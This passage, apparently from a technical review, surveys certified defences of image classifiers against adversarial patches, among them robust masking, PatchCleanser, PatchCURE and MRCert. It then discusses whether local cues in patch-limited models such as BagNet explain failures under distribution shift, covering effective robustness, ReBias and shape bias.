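This procedure puts a ceiling on every wrong class. Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the attacked cells and e the evidence the attacker creates inside them. The deleted window contains evidence e′, which is at least e, because the attacked area was one of the candidates and the procedure picks the strongest. What remains is

t + e − e′ ≤ t

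A wrong class cannot end up with more evidence than the unaltered cells already gave it, however extreme the attacker makes the evidence. The attacker may set the true class's evidence to zero in the cells within reach, and the procedure then deletes that class's strongest remaining window. The image is certified if, for every location of the adversarial patch, the true class still has more evidence than the upper bound for every wrong class.

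In the row of 11 votes, the ceiling for the wrong class is 2. The correct class keeps 6 votes after the attack and at least 4 after the deletion, so robust masking certifies this case too.

Deleting the strongest window from every class only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images. The BagNet-17 that Xiang and colleagues used scored 56.5% on ImageNet without any defence and 54.6% with robust masking. They also masked windows at every position on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. With windows of 8 by 8 cells, average accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.7%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a typical BagNet decision depends on many patches that each contribute modestly.

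Training again made a large difference. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet with the strongest window of the true class deleted, which imitates the worst case in the proof. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy against a 2% adversarial patch from 13.3% to 26.0% and left clean accuracy about the same. Most of PatchGuard's advantage over clipped BagNet on ImageNet therefore comes from this training. On CIFAR-10, a larger share of the advantage was already present with conventional training. Against a 2.4% patch, certified accuracy was 9.3% for clipped BagNet, 31.7% for robust masking with conventional training and 47.3% for robust masking with the special training.

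The best width for the image patch is a compromise between clean accuracy and resistance to attack. On ImageNette, with a 2% adversarial patch, BagNet-33 had the highest clean accuracy (96.3%, compared with 95.0% for BagNet-17 and 91.8% for BagNet-9), but BagNet-17 had the highest certified accuracy (86.7%, compared with 86.0% for BagNet-33 and 82.8% for BagNet-9), because an adversarial patch can affect more of BagNet-33's cells.

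### Votes from many crops

Cutting up the input also produces small receptive fields, without changing the network. De-randomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, classifies many small crops of a photograph separately and counts their votes. In the ImageNet version that Xiang and colleagues tested, each crop is a strip 25 pixels wide across the whole photograph, and a ResNet-50 classifies it or abstains if its confidence is below 0.2. The certificate again requires a lead of more than 2k votes, where k is the number of strips that the patch can touch.

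A strip starts at every pixel, so s is 1 in the counting formula. These photographs are 299 pixels wide, and a 2% adversarial patch is about 42 pixels wide. The patch can touch 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 strips, between a fifth and a quarter of the total, so the correct class must win by a very wide margin.

Xiang and colleagues compared the early methods on ImageNet. The last three columns give certified accuracy for adversarial patches that cover 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels, and clean accuracy is for the 2% setting:

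| Method | Clean accuracy | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Robust masking on strips | 43.6% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Robust masking on BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |

Voting over strips gave lower clean accuracy than BagNet-17, even though a strip contains about 26 times as many pixels as a BagNet-17 patch, so lack of context can't explain the difference. The training objective is a more likely reason, because the strip classifier learns to identify the object from each strip separately, while BagNet learns to classify the image from the combined evidence of its patches. De-randomised smoothing also has to run the network once for every strip, so it took 388 milliseconds per image on ImageNette, compared with 17 for robust masking on BagNet-17.

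### PatchCleanser masks the input

PatchCleanser, published in 2022, does not need small receptive fields at all. It covers parts of the photograph before classifying it, so it works with any classifier. The defender prepares a set of square masks such that every possible adversarial patch of the stated size lies entirely under at least one of them, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the photograph once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
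2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask, one at a time.
3. If an answer stays the same under all these second masks, return it. If no minority answer does, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose the correct label is "wolf" and mask M completely covers the adversarial patch. The network then receives a masked version of the clean photograph, so it outputs "wolf" and continues to do so under any second mask. If a different first mask leaves the patch visible and the network outputs "elephant", adding M as the second mask hides the patch and changes the output to "wolf", so the procedure rejects "elephant". The procedure therefore returns "wolf" whether it starts as the majority or the minority answer.

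*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against an adversarial patch covering 2% of the image. Its certified accuracy is more than twice that of robust masking on BagNet-17, and its clean accuracy is 29 points higher. This version of PatchCleanser uses a ViT-B classifier, which scores 84.8% without a defence, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by about one point.

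A defence with n masks usually needs n predictions for a clean photograph and may need up to n² for an attacked one. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *PatchCURE* that such defences require 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network.

### PatchCURE splits the network

PatchCURE reduces this computation by applying the masks partway through the network. The early layers have small receptive fields and run once. The defence then masks the resulting features in two rounds, as PatchCleanser does with pixels, and only the later layers, which can have large receptive fields, run again for each mask. The counting formula gives the mask size because it bounds the area of features that the adversarial patch can affect.

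For the early layers, Xiang and colleagues used either BagNet or a modified ViT-B in which tokens exchange information only within small groups. With groups of 2 by 2 tokens, each feature depends on a 32-by-32-pixel square. An adversarial patch 32 pixels wide can overlap at most two groups in each direction, so it can affect at most four groups, or 16 of the 196 tokens. With ordinary attention in these layers, the patch could affect all 196.

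The position of the split determines the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If the split comes before the first layer, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser. If it comes after the last layer, the masks act on purely local features, and only the averaging and the linear classifier have to run again, which takes very little time. The fastest versions ran at about the speed of an undefended network, and their clean and certified accuracy was 16 to 23 points higher than earlier defences with similar speed.

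### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The following figures are for ImageNet and an adversarial patch that is 32 pixels wide and covers 2% of the image. Smoothed ViT applies de-randomised smoothing to vision transformers, and VOT is a newer defence in the same family.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT | 69.3% | 38.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
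| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | Lyu and colleagues |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | Lyu and colleagues |

The highest figure comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which claims to need only one round of masking. It places the masks so that any possible adversarial patch is covered by six of them. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, CertMask returns the class that appears exactly six times, or the majority class if there is none.

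The paper's four theorems concern where the masks must lie, and none of them proves that this voting rule returns the correct class. Suppose that six masks hide the adversarial patch and give the correct class, "wolf", a seventh hides enough of it to give "wolf" as well, and all the others give "elephant". "Wolf" then appears seven times instead of six, so CertMask returns "elephant". A certificate would have to rule out every pattern that could cause such an error. PatchCleanser uses its second round to settle this kind of disagreement. Until someone proves the missing step, the 75.5% is better read as accuracy under masking than as a guarantee, and PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the highest figure in the table supported by a complete argument.

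*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness in PatchCleanser and PatchCURE. They certify clean test images in advance, but someone using the classifier does not know whether a new image is clean. If the defender runs the same check on an image in which an adversarial patch has changed the network's answer from "wolf" to "elephant", the mask that hides the patch brings back "wolf", so the answers disagree and the check fails. The defence may still return the right answer for such an image, but it can never certify that answer.

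MRCert solves this problem by requiring agreement under more masks, up to four at once. It can then certify an image even after an attack, but far fewer images pass. On ImageNet, 15.6% of the test images met the condition that guarantees a certificate both before and after an attack with a 32-pixel adversarial patch, and 38.7% met it for a 16-pixel patch. In a trial with real attacks on 500 photographs, MRCert correctly classified and certified 24.8% of the images attacked with 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE certified none. However, PatchCURE classified more of the images correctly, 62.2% compared with 49.0% for MRCert.

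### What the loss of clean accuracy says about context

PatchGuard's clean accuracy is 54.6%, about 21 points below the 76.1% of the undefended ResNet-50 in the same study. Robust masking accounts for only about 2 of these points. The rest is the gap between the undefended BagNet-17 and ResNet-50, which reflects all of BagNet's restrictions together, not just its lack of wider context.

The results for voting suggest that older networks and training methods also made small regions look less useful than they are. De-randomised smoothing and Smoothed ViT both classify restricted parts of the image and count votes. De-randomised smoothing scored 44.4% on clean images with a ResNet-50, and Smoothed ViT scored 69.3% with a vision transformer. The 25-point gain therefore came mainly from a better classifier for each part, although the two methods also differ in details such as image size.

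Context still appears to improve accuracy considerably. VOT, the best of the voting defences in the table, scores 12.5 points lower than PatchCleanser on clean images, and both use vision transformers. This is a fairer comparison than one between BagNet and a modern transformer, but the gap is not due to context alone, because counting votes also prevents the classifier from combining clues from different regions and discards how strongly each region supports a class.

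PatchCleanser's results also show that a network can use the whole image without depending on any one part of it. Its ViT-B classified 62.1% of the test photographs correctly under every pair of masks. The evidence in these photographs must be redundant, but it is unclear from this test what kind of evidence it is. A network could recognise a half-covered wolf by its remaining fur and ears, as a bag of local features would, or by an outline still clear despite the gaps.

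### Attacks outside the certificates

Each certificate holds only for adversarial patches up to the size the defender chose. A defender who is unsure of the size can assume a larger one and lose a little certified accuracy. On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of the images against a patch covering 1% of the image when its window was sized for that patch, and 87.1% when the window was sized for a 3% patch. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the patch's shape mattered less than its area, but the defender also has to allow for the shape in advance.

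The clipping certificate also cannot succeed once the attacker reaches half of the cells, because the winning class can lead by at most one point per cell. The largest square area below half is 18 by 18 cells for BagNet-17, which corresponds to an adversarial patch 128 pixels wide, and 16 by 16 cells for BagNet-33, which corresponds to 96 pixels. Robust masking still certified 50.7% of ImageNette images against an adversarial patch of 96 by 96 pixels, which is large enough to hide many objects. An adversarial patch 192 pixels wide can reach every cell in BagNet-17's 26 by 26 grid.

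Several adversarial patches are harder to defend against than a single one of the same total area, because they can lie far apart. The clipping certificate can handle them by adding up the cells that each one reaches. Two 32-pixel adversarial patches reach up to 72 cells of BagNet-17, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 144. PatchGuard's single window cannot cover two distant adversarial patches, and PatchCleanser needs four masks at once instead of two. This four-mask condition is the same as the one for MRCert's guarantee before and after an attack, so the 15.6% also applies to PatchCURE against two 32-pixel adversarial patches. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certifies no images against two adversarial patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger, and that its original BagNet version fails against two of any size.

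Instead of replacing a visible region, an attacker can add a faint pattern to every pixel, often too faint for people to notice. No mask can cover such a pattern without covering the entire photograph. Small receptive fields do not help either, since the attacker can affect all 676 cells of BagNet-17. The clipping certificate would then require a lead of more than 1,352 points, twice the largest possible lead.

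## Distribution shift and patch-limited models as biased references

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a network learned from and those it has to classify, such as a switch from photographs to cartoons. Brendel and Bethge suggested that reliance on local cues might explain why networks perform poorly under such shifts. In their view, a network trained on photographs recognises a cat by its fur and eyes, so it "will inevitably fail" on cartoon-like images that lack these features.

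If they are right, a BagNet should lose more accuracy on cartoons and sketches than an ordinary network that classifies photographs equally well, because it can use only local cues. Training a network to avoid local cues should also make it more accurate on shifted images. Few measurements are relevant to the first prediction. The second has led to training methods that use a patch-limited model as an example of what a network should not learn.

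### Separating robustness from accuracy

BagNet-33 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on photographs, so it would probably be less accurate on cartoons too, whatever cues it used. A fair comparison has to allow for this. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, do so with a measure they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

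Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a network with standard accuracy x. β comes from a straight line fitted to the accuracies of 78 standard networks, after converting each accuracy x to ln(x / (1 − x)). A network on this line has an effective robustness of zero.

In their example, one network's accuracy drops from 80% to 75% on the shifted images, and another's drops from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on those images, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5, so they call the first more robust. Effective robustness can also mislead, because a training method can raise it while lowering both accuracies. They therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes in a given network. A useful method should improve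 both effective and relative robustness.

Their 204 networks do not include a BagNet, but they do include VGG-16, the ordinary network that behaved most like a BagNet in Brendel and Bethge's comparisons. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set, VGG-16's effective robustness is −0.3 points. Four ordinary training runs of ResNet-50 range from −0.8 to 0.3, so VGG-16 loses no more accuracy than expected. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the objects in ImageNetV2 still have their local features, such as a cat's fur and eyes.

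Sketches and cartoons would be a better test, and BagNet-17 could be compared on them with SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network in Taori and colleagues' collection. The two have nearly the same top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, 58.3% for the retrained BagNet-17 and 58.2% for SqueezeNet. If BagNet-17 did much worse than SqueezeNet on sketches, its restrictions would be the likely reason.

### BagNets on shifted images

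Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 benchmark comes close to providing this test. It has 17 sets of altered images, with responses from 90 people and 52 networks, but none of the networks is a BagNet. They separately compared BagNet-9's errors with ResNet-50's on five of the sets and found low agreement, which does not show how accurate BagNet-9 was. Their toolbox, *modelvshuman*, accepts PyTorch networks, and Brendel and Bethge released BagNet in PyTorch, so the missing accuracies would be easy to obtain.

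Two smaller experiments measured BagNets after a shift. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a task in which a network has to detect a closed contour in an image that also contains other lines, called flankers. The task seems to require following the whole contour, yet BagNet-33 reached close to 90% accuracy, and its heatmaps pointed to a distinctive local feature. When the researchers changed the images so that many flankers consisted of shorter line segments, which hid the feature BagNet had apparently relied on, it failed. They inferred that a ResNet-50-based network trained on the same task did not depend heavily on that feature.

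This result fits the prediction that a BagNet's accuracy falls further than an ordinary network's. But artificial line drawings with a single decisive feature are far simpler than ImageNet photographs, where a BagNet adds up many weak cues.

The other experiment, in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) by Jain, Tsipras and Madry, shows no such difference. A standard network classified only 14.0% of the test images correctly and a BagNet 13.1%, while two networks that saw only the edges in each image scored 55% and 56%. Edge detection discards colour, so the standard network and the BagNet had probably learned a colour cue that no longer held in the test images. Because both accuracies were so low, the BagNet had little room to do worse than the standard network.

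These results do not show whether BagNets lose more accuracy than ordinary networks that are equally good on photographs. The closest evidence from ImageNet comes from Qin and colleagues' transformer, which was trained only on shuffled images and lost more accuracy on artistic renditions than on photographs. However, that model is far less restricted than a BagNet.

### Where ordinary networks fall short of people

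The 2021 benchmark also supports the conjecture indirectly. People were more robust than the networks on five of its 17 sets, which contain sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture. Most of these lack the fine surface detail of a photograph, and in the last set that detail matches the wrong object. Networks matched or exceeded people on the other 12 sets, which include noise, low contrast and false colours. However, one of the 12 is a counterexample, because it consists of photographs in the style of paintings, which have also lost their original texture.

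Averaged over all 17 sets of such images, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people, who saw each image for only a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues found that a larger training set improved accuracy on altered images more than any change of architecture did.

Taori and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and on a large set of sketches. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images did much better than the rest. Other large training sets gave almost no benefit, so size alone is not enough. They point out that the Instagram images may include drawings and paintings. If so, the networks could have learned the local features of cartoons, such as the outline of a pointed ear, instead of switching to global shape. Their success would then show that networks can recognize cartoons, but they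 might still depend on local cues to do it.

### ReBias: independence from a local model

In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), Bahng and colleagues turned the conjecture into a training method called ReBias. It trains a network to be statistically independent of a class of models that can use only the unwanted cue. For texture, these are models with small receptive fields. The method needs no labels for the cue, but the designer has to know which class of models captures it.

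The *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproducibility study of ReBias, gives the objective as

min over f of [ L(f, x, y) + λ · max over g in G of HSIC(f, g) ]

L is the ordinary classification loss for photographs x with labels y, HSIC measures how strongly two models' outputs depend on each other, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training works as a contest between the two models:

1. Train local models on the same data, deliberately letting them overfit.
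2. Look for the local model g whose outputs depend most on those of f.
3. Change f so that it classifies well but depends less on this g.
4. Repeat, since f may have moved to another local cue that a different g can capture.

HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion. Ordinary covariance detects only straight-line relationships between two quantities, and the outputs of two networks can be related in more complicated ways. HSIC therefore starts from two kernels, functions that measure how similar two outputs are. The radial basis function kernel, for example, is

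k(u, u′) = exp(−‖u − u′‖² / 2σ²)

where u and u′ are a model's outputs for two photographs and σ sets the scale. It is 1 for identical outputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. Such a kernel implicitly describes each output by a very long list of nonlinear features. HSIC takes the covariance of every feature of one model's output with every feature of the other's, squares these covariances and adds them up:

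HSIC(U, V) = ‖C(U, V)‖²

Here C(U, V) holds all the covariances. With radial basis function kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when U and V are independent.

A simpler kernel makes the calculation easy to follow. Let it be 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. HSIC then becomes

HSIC = Σ [P(u, v) − P(u) P(v)]²

with the sum running over all pairs of answers. Suppose that half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and that f and g each classify 90% of both kinds correctly, with unrelated errors. Both answer "cat" on 41% of the photographs, both answer "dog" on another 41%, and they disagree in each direction on 9%. If the answers were independent, each combination would have a share of 25%. HSIC is therefore 4 × 0.16², or about 0.10.

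Even if the two classifiers in this example use entirely different cues, say fur and outline, their answers depend on each other because both depend on the animal in the photograph. HSIC penalises this dependence too, which limits accuracy. If f were fully independent of g, it would agree with g on exactly half of the photographs, and at best it would be right on all of that half. On the other half, f could be right only where g is wrong, and g is wrong on 10% of all photographs. So f could be right on at most 60%, although g is right on 90%.

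ReBias avoids this extreme because λ can be small, which lets f stop reducing the dependence once going further would lower accuracy too much. The calculation still shows that the method suits some data better than others. If the local cue works only by coincidence in the training images, giving it up lowers accuracy there but may raise it on images where the coincidence doesn't hold. On ImageNet, where BagNet-33 classifies about 65% of photographs correctly at the first guess, strong independence from local models would require giving up many correct answers.

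### Penalising what single patches reveal

Wang, Ge and colleagues proposed a related method in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They call it patch-wise adversarial regularisation. "Adversarial" here refers to a second classifier that works against the network, not to an attacker. This small classifier h tries to name the object from the features of a single image patch, and the network learns features that make it fail. In simplified form, the objective is

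min over f, max over h of [ L(f(x), y) − (λ/N) Σₚ L(h(zₚ), y) ]

Here zₚ is the feature vector of patch p and N is the number of patches. Training adjusts the classifier h to minimize the second loss, and adjusts the network to maximize that loss while minimizing its own. If fur in a single patch is enough for h to predict "cat", training pushes the network to represent fur less clearly and to rely on patterns that extend over several patches.

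A ReBias reference model can combine local evidence from the whole photograph, as BagNet does, whereas the classifier h makes a prediction from each patch separately and may miss cues that are weak individually but strong together. Suppose each of 576 patches has a 55% chance of indicating the correct one of two classes. A classifier that sees one patch would be barely better than chance, but a majority vote over all of them would be right about 99% of the time if the patches were independent. Real patches overlap and resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller. BagNet's decisions still depend on modest evidence from many patches, so a mild penalty on single patches could leave much of this strategy intact.

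Wang and colleagues tested several variants on standard datasets for domain adaptation and domain generalisation, in which training and test images come from different sources, such as photographs and drawings. They report that the results favoured their method, especially when the methods had no information about each image's source.

To test it on a larger scale, they built ImageNet-Sketch, the set of sketches that Taori and colleagues later used. It has about as many images as the ImageNet validation set and the same 1,000 classes, so a network trained on ImageNet photographs can be tested on it without further training. Sketches remove colour and most surface texture but keep local shape, so better accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch suggests that a network depends less on texture, but not necessarily that it uses global shape.

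### Combining local and shape-based models

Jain, Tsipras and Madry keep the local model and add a different kind. Each model has a feature prior, which is a restriction on the features it can use. BagNet can use only local features, while the two edge networks receive only the output of a standard edge detector, Canny or Sobel, which suppresses texture. They hope that models with different restrictions make different mistakes.

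One way to use patch-limited models is in an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Suppose two models each classify 70% of the images correctly. The ensemble gains nothing if they fail on the same images, but if their errors are independent, at least one model is right on 91% of the images. The ensemble still needs a way to tell which one to trust. BagNet-9's low error consistency with ResNet-50 suggests that the two would make different mistakes in an ensemble, but BagNet-9 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50.

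The other way is co-training, which uses additional images without labels. Each model guesses labels for these images, and both models then learn from a shared collection of guesses, called pseudo-labels. At the end, a standard network without any restriction learns from the pseudo-labels as well. In self-training, the comparison method, each model learns only from its own guesses. The table gives accuracy in the experiment where the standard network and BagNet had failed:

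| Models | Labelled images only | After adding pseudo-labels | Standard network trained on the pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network alone | 13.99% | 17.56% | 17.81% |
| BagNet alone | 13.10% | 13.53% | 14.65% |
| Canny alone | 55.95% | 57.31% | 57.81% |
| Sobel alone | 55.11% | 56.12% | 57.16% |
| Canny and BagNet | 55.95% and 13.10% | 57.74% and 55.33% | 57.85% |
| Sobel and BagNet | 55.11% and 13.10% | 57.71% and 54.61% | 57.60% |

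Co-training with an edge network raised BagNet's accuracy by more than 40 points, to about 55%, without changing its design. Local features were therefore sufficient for that accuracy, but BagNet had learned the wrong ones from the labelled images. This shows that a network can fail after a distribution shift because it learned a misleading local cue from its training data, even when other local cues would have worked. Brendel and Bethge's conjecture does not distinguish this kind of failure from one where local cues are insufficient.

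Almost all the help went from the edge-based models to BagNet. The final standard network reached 57.85% accuracy with pseudo-labels from both Canny and BagNet, and 57.81% with pseudo-labels from Canny alone, a difference far below the margin of error of about 0.9 points. Adding BagNet to Sobel raised accuracy by 0.44 points, also within the margin. BagNet was a poor teacher here because the experiment put it at a disadvantage. It might be the better teacher on data where local cues are reliable but shapes are not.

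### Does more shape bias make networks more robust?

All of these methods assume that a network becomes more robust when it relies less on texture or other local cues. Geirhos and colleagues stated a version of this in the title of their 2018 paper, which includes the words "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". They increased shape bias by training ResNet-50 on photographs restyled as paintings, and Taori and colleagues later included these networks in their tests. The third column below is average accuracy over 38 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. ShuffleNet is a small network with no special training.

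| Network | ImageNet | Corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, painting styles | 60.2% | 39.4% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50, both | 74.6% | 47.9% | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50, both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 44.0% | 0.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 60.6% | 23.6% | −0.3 |

Training only on images in painting styles made the network far more robust to corruption than ShuffleNet, which is about as accurate on clean photographs. But it was still slightly less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary ResNet-50, so the training had no practical benefit. Training on both stylized images and ordinary photographs was more useful. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6 points and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 1.5. On ImageNetV2, the gain in effective robustness roughly cancels this loss.

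These gains could come from the variety that painting styles add to the training images rather than from shape bias. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause errors, is a useful comparison because it raises shape bias without painting styles. In the 2021 benchmark, five ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of adversarial training had steadily higher shape bias but became more vulnerable to random image degradations. Rotating the images by 90 degrees lowered the networks' accuracy by 50%.

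Adversarial training does help on drawings. Taori and colleagues found that several adversarially trained networks had high effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) studied 326 networks and also found that adversarial training improved shape bias and robustness to a change of image type, while lowering ordinary accuracy. Their five test sets for this kind of robustness consist of renditions, sketches, painting styles, line drawings or silhouettes, the images for which Brendel and Bethge's conjecture is most plausible.

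Even there, shape bias is a poor predictor of an individual network's robustness. Among five adversarially trained networks that Hesse and colleagues list together, a ViT-B has the highest shape bias (0.77) but the lowest robustness (0.50), while a ConvNeXt-B with a shape bias of 0.74 has the highest robustness (0.80). Five networks are too few for a general conclusion, but *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi and colleagues, 2021) and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) also found that shape bias does not reliably predict robustness. The weak relationship may partly reflect how researchers measure the use of shape, since Doshi and colleagues' Configural Shape Score correlated more closely with accuracy on noisy images than shape bias did.

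### Local cues that are worth keeping

The main objection to suppressing local cues is that many of them are valid. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may not help, or may even lower accuracy on images like the training data, when local patterns do predict the label. They reply that such patterns may be less reliable than larger ones on other kinds of images. Hesse and colleagues count shape bias as desirable in their ranking but add that some applications may benefit from more attention to texture.

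Which side is right depends on the cue and on the shift. BagNet recognises a tench partly by the fingers of the angler holding it and a flamingo by its beak. Relying on fingers would fail when the fish is in the water, whereas the beak is part of the bird and would still be there in a new setting, and often in a drawing. Both cues fit into a small image patch and predict the label in the training photographs, so neither a ReBias reference model nor a patch classifier can distinguish them. A training method needs further information to separate them, such as images in which only one of the cues fails.
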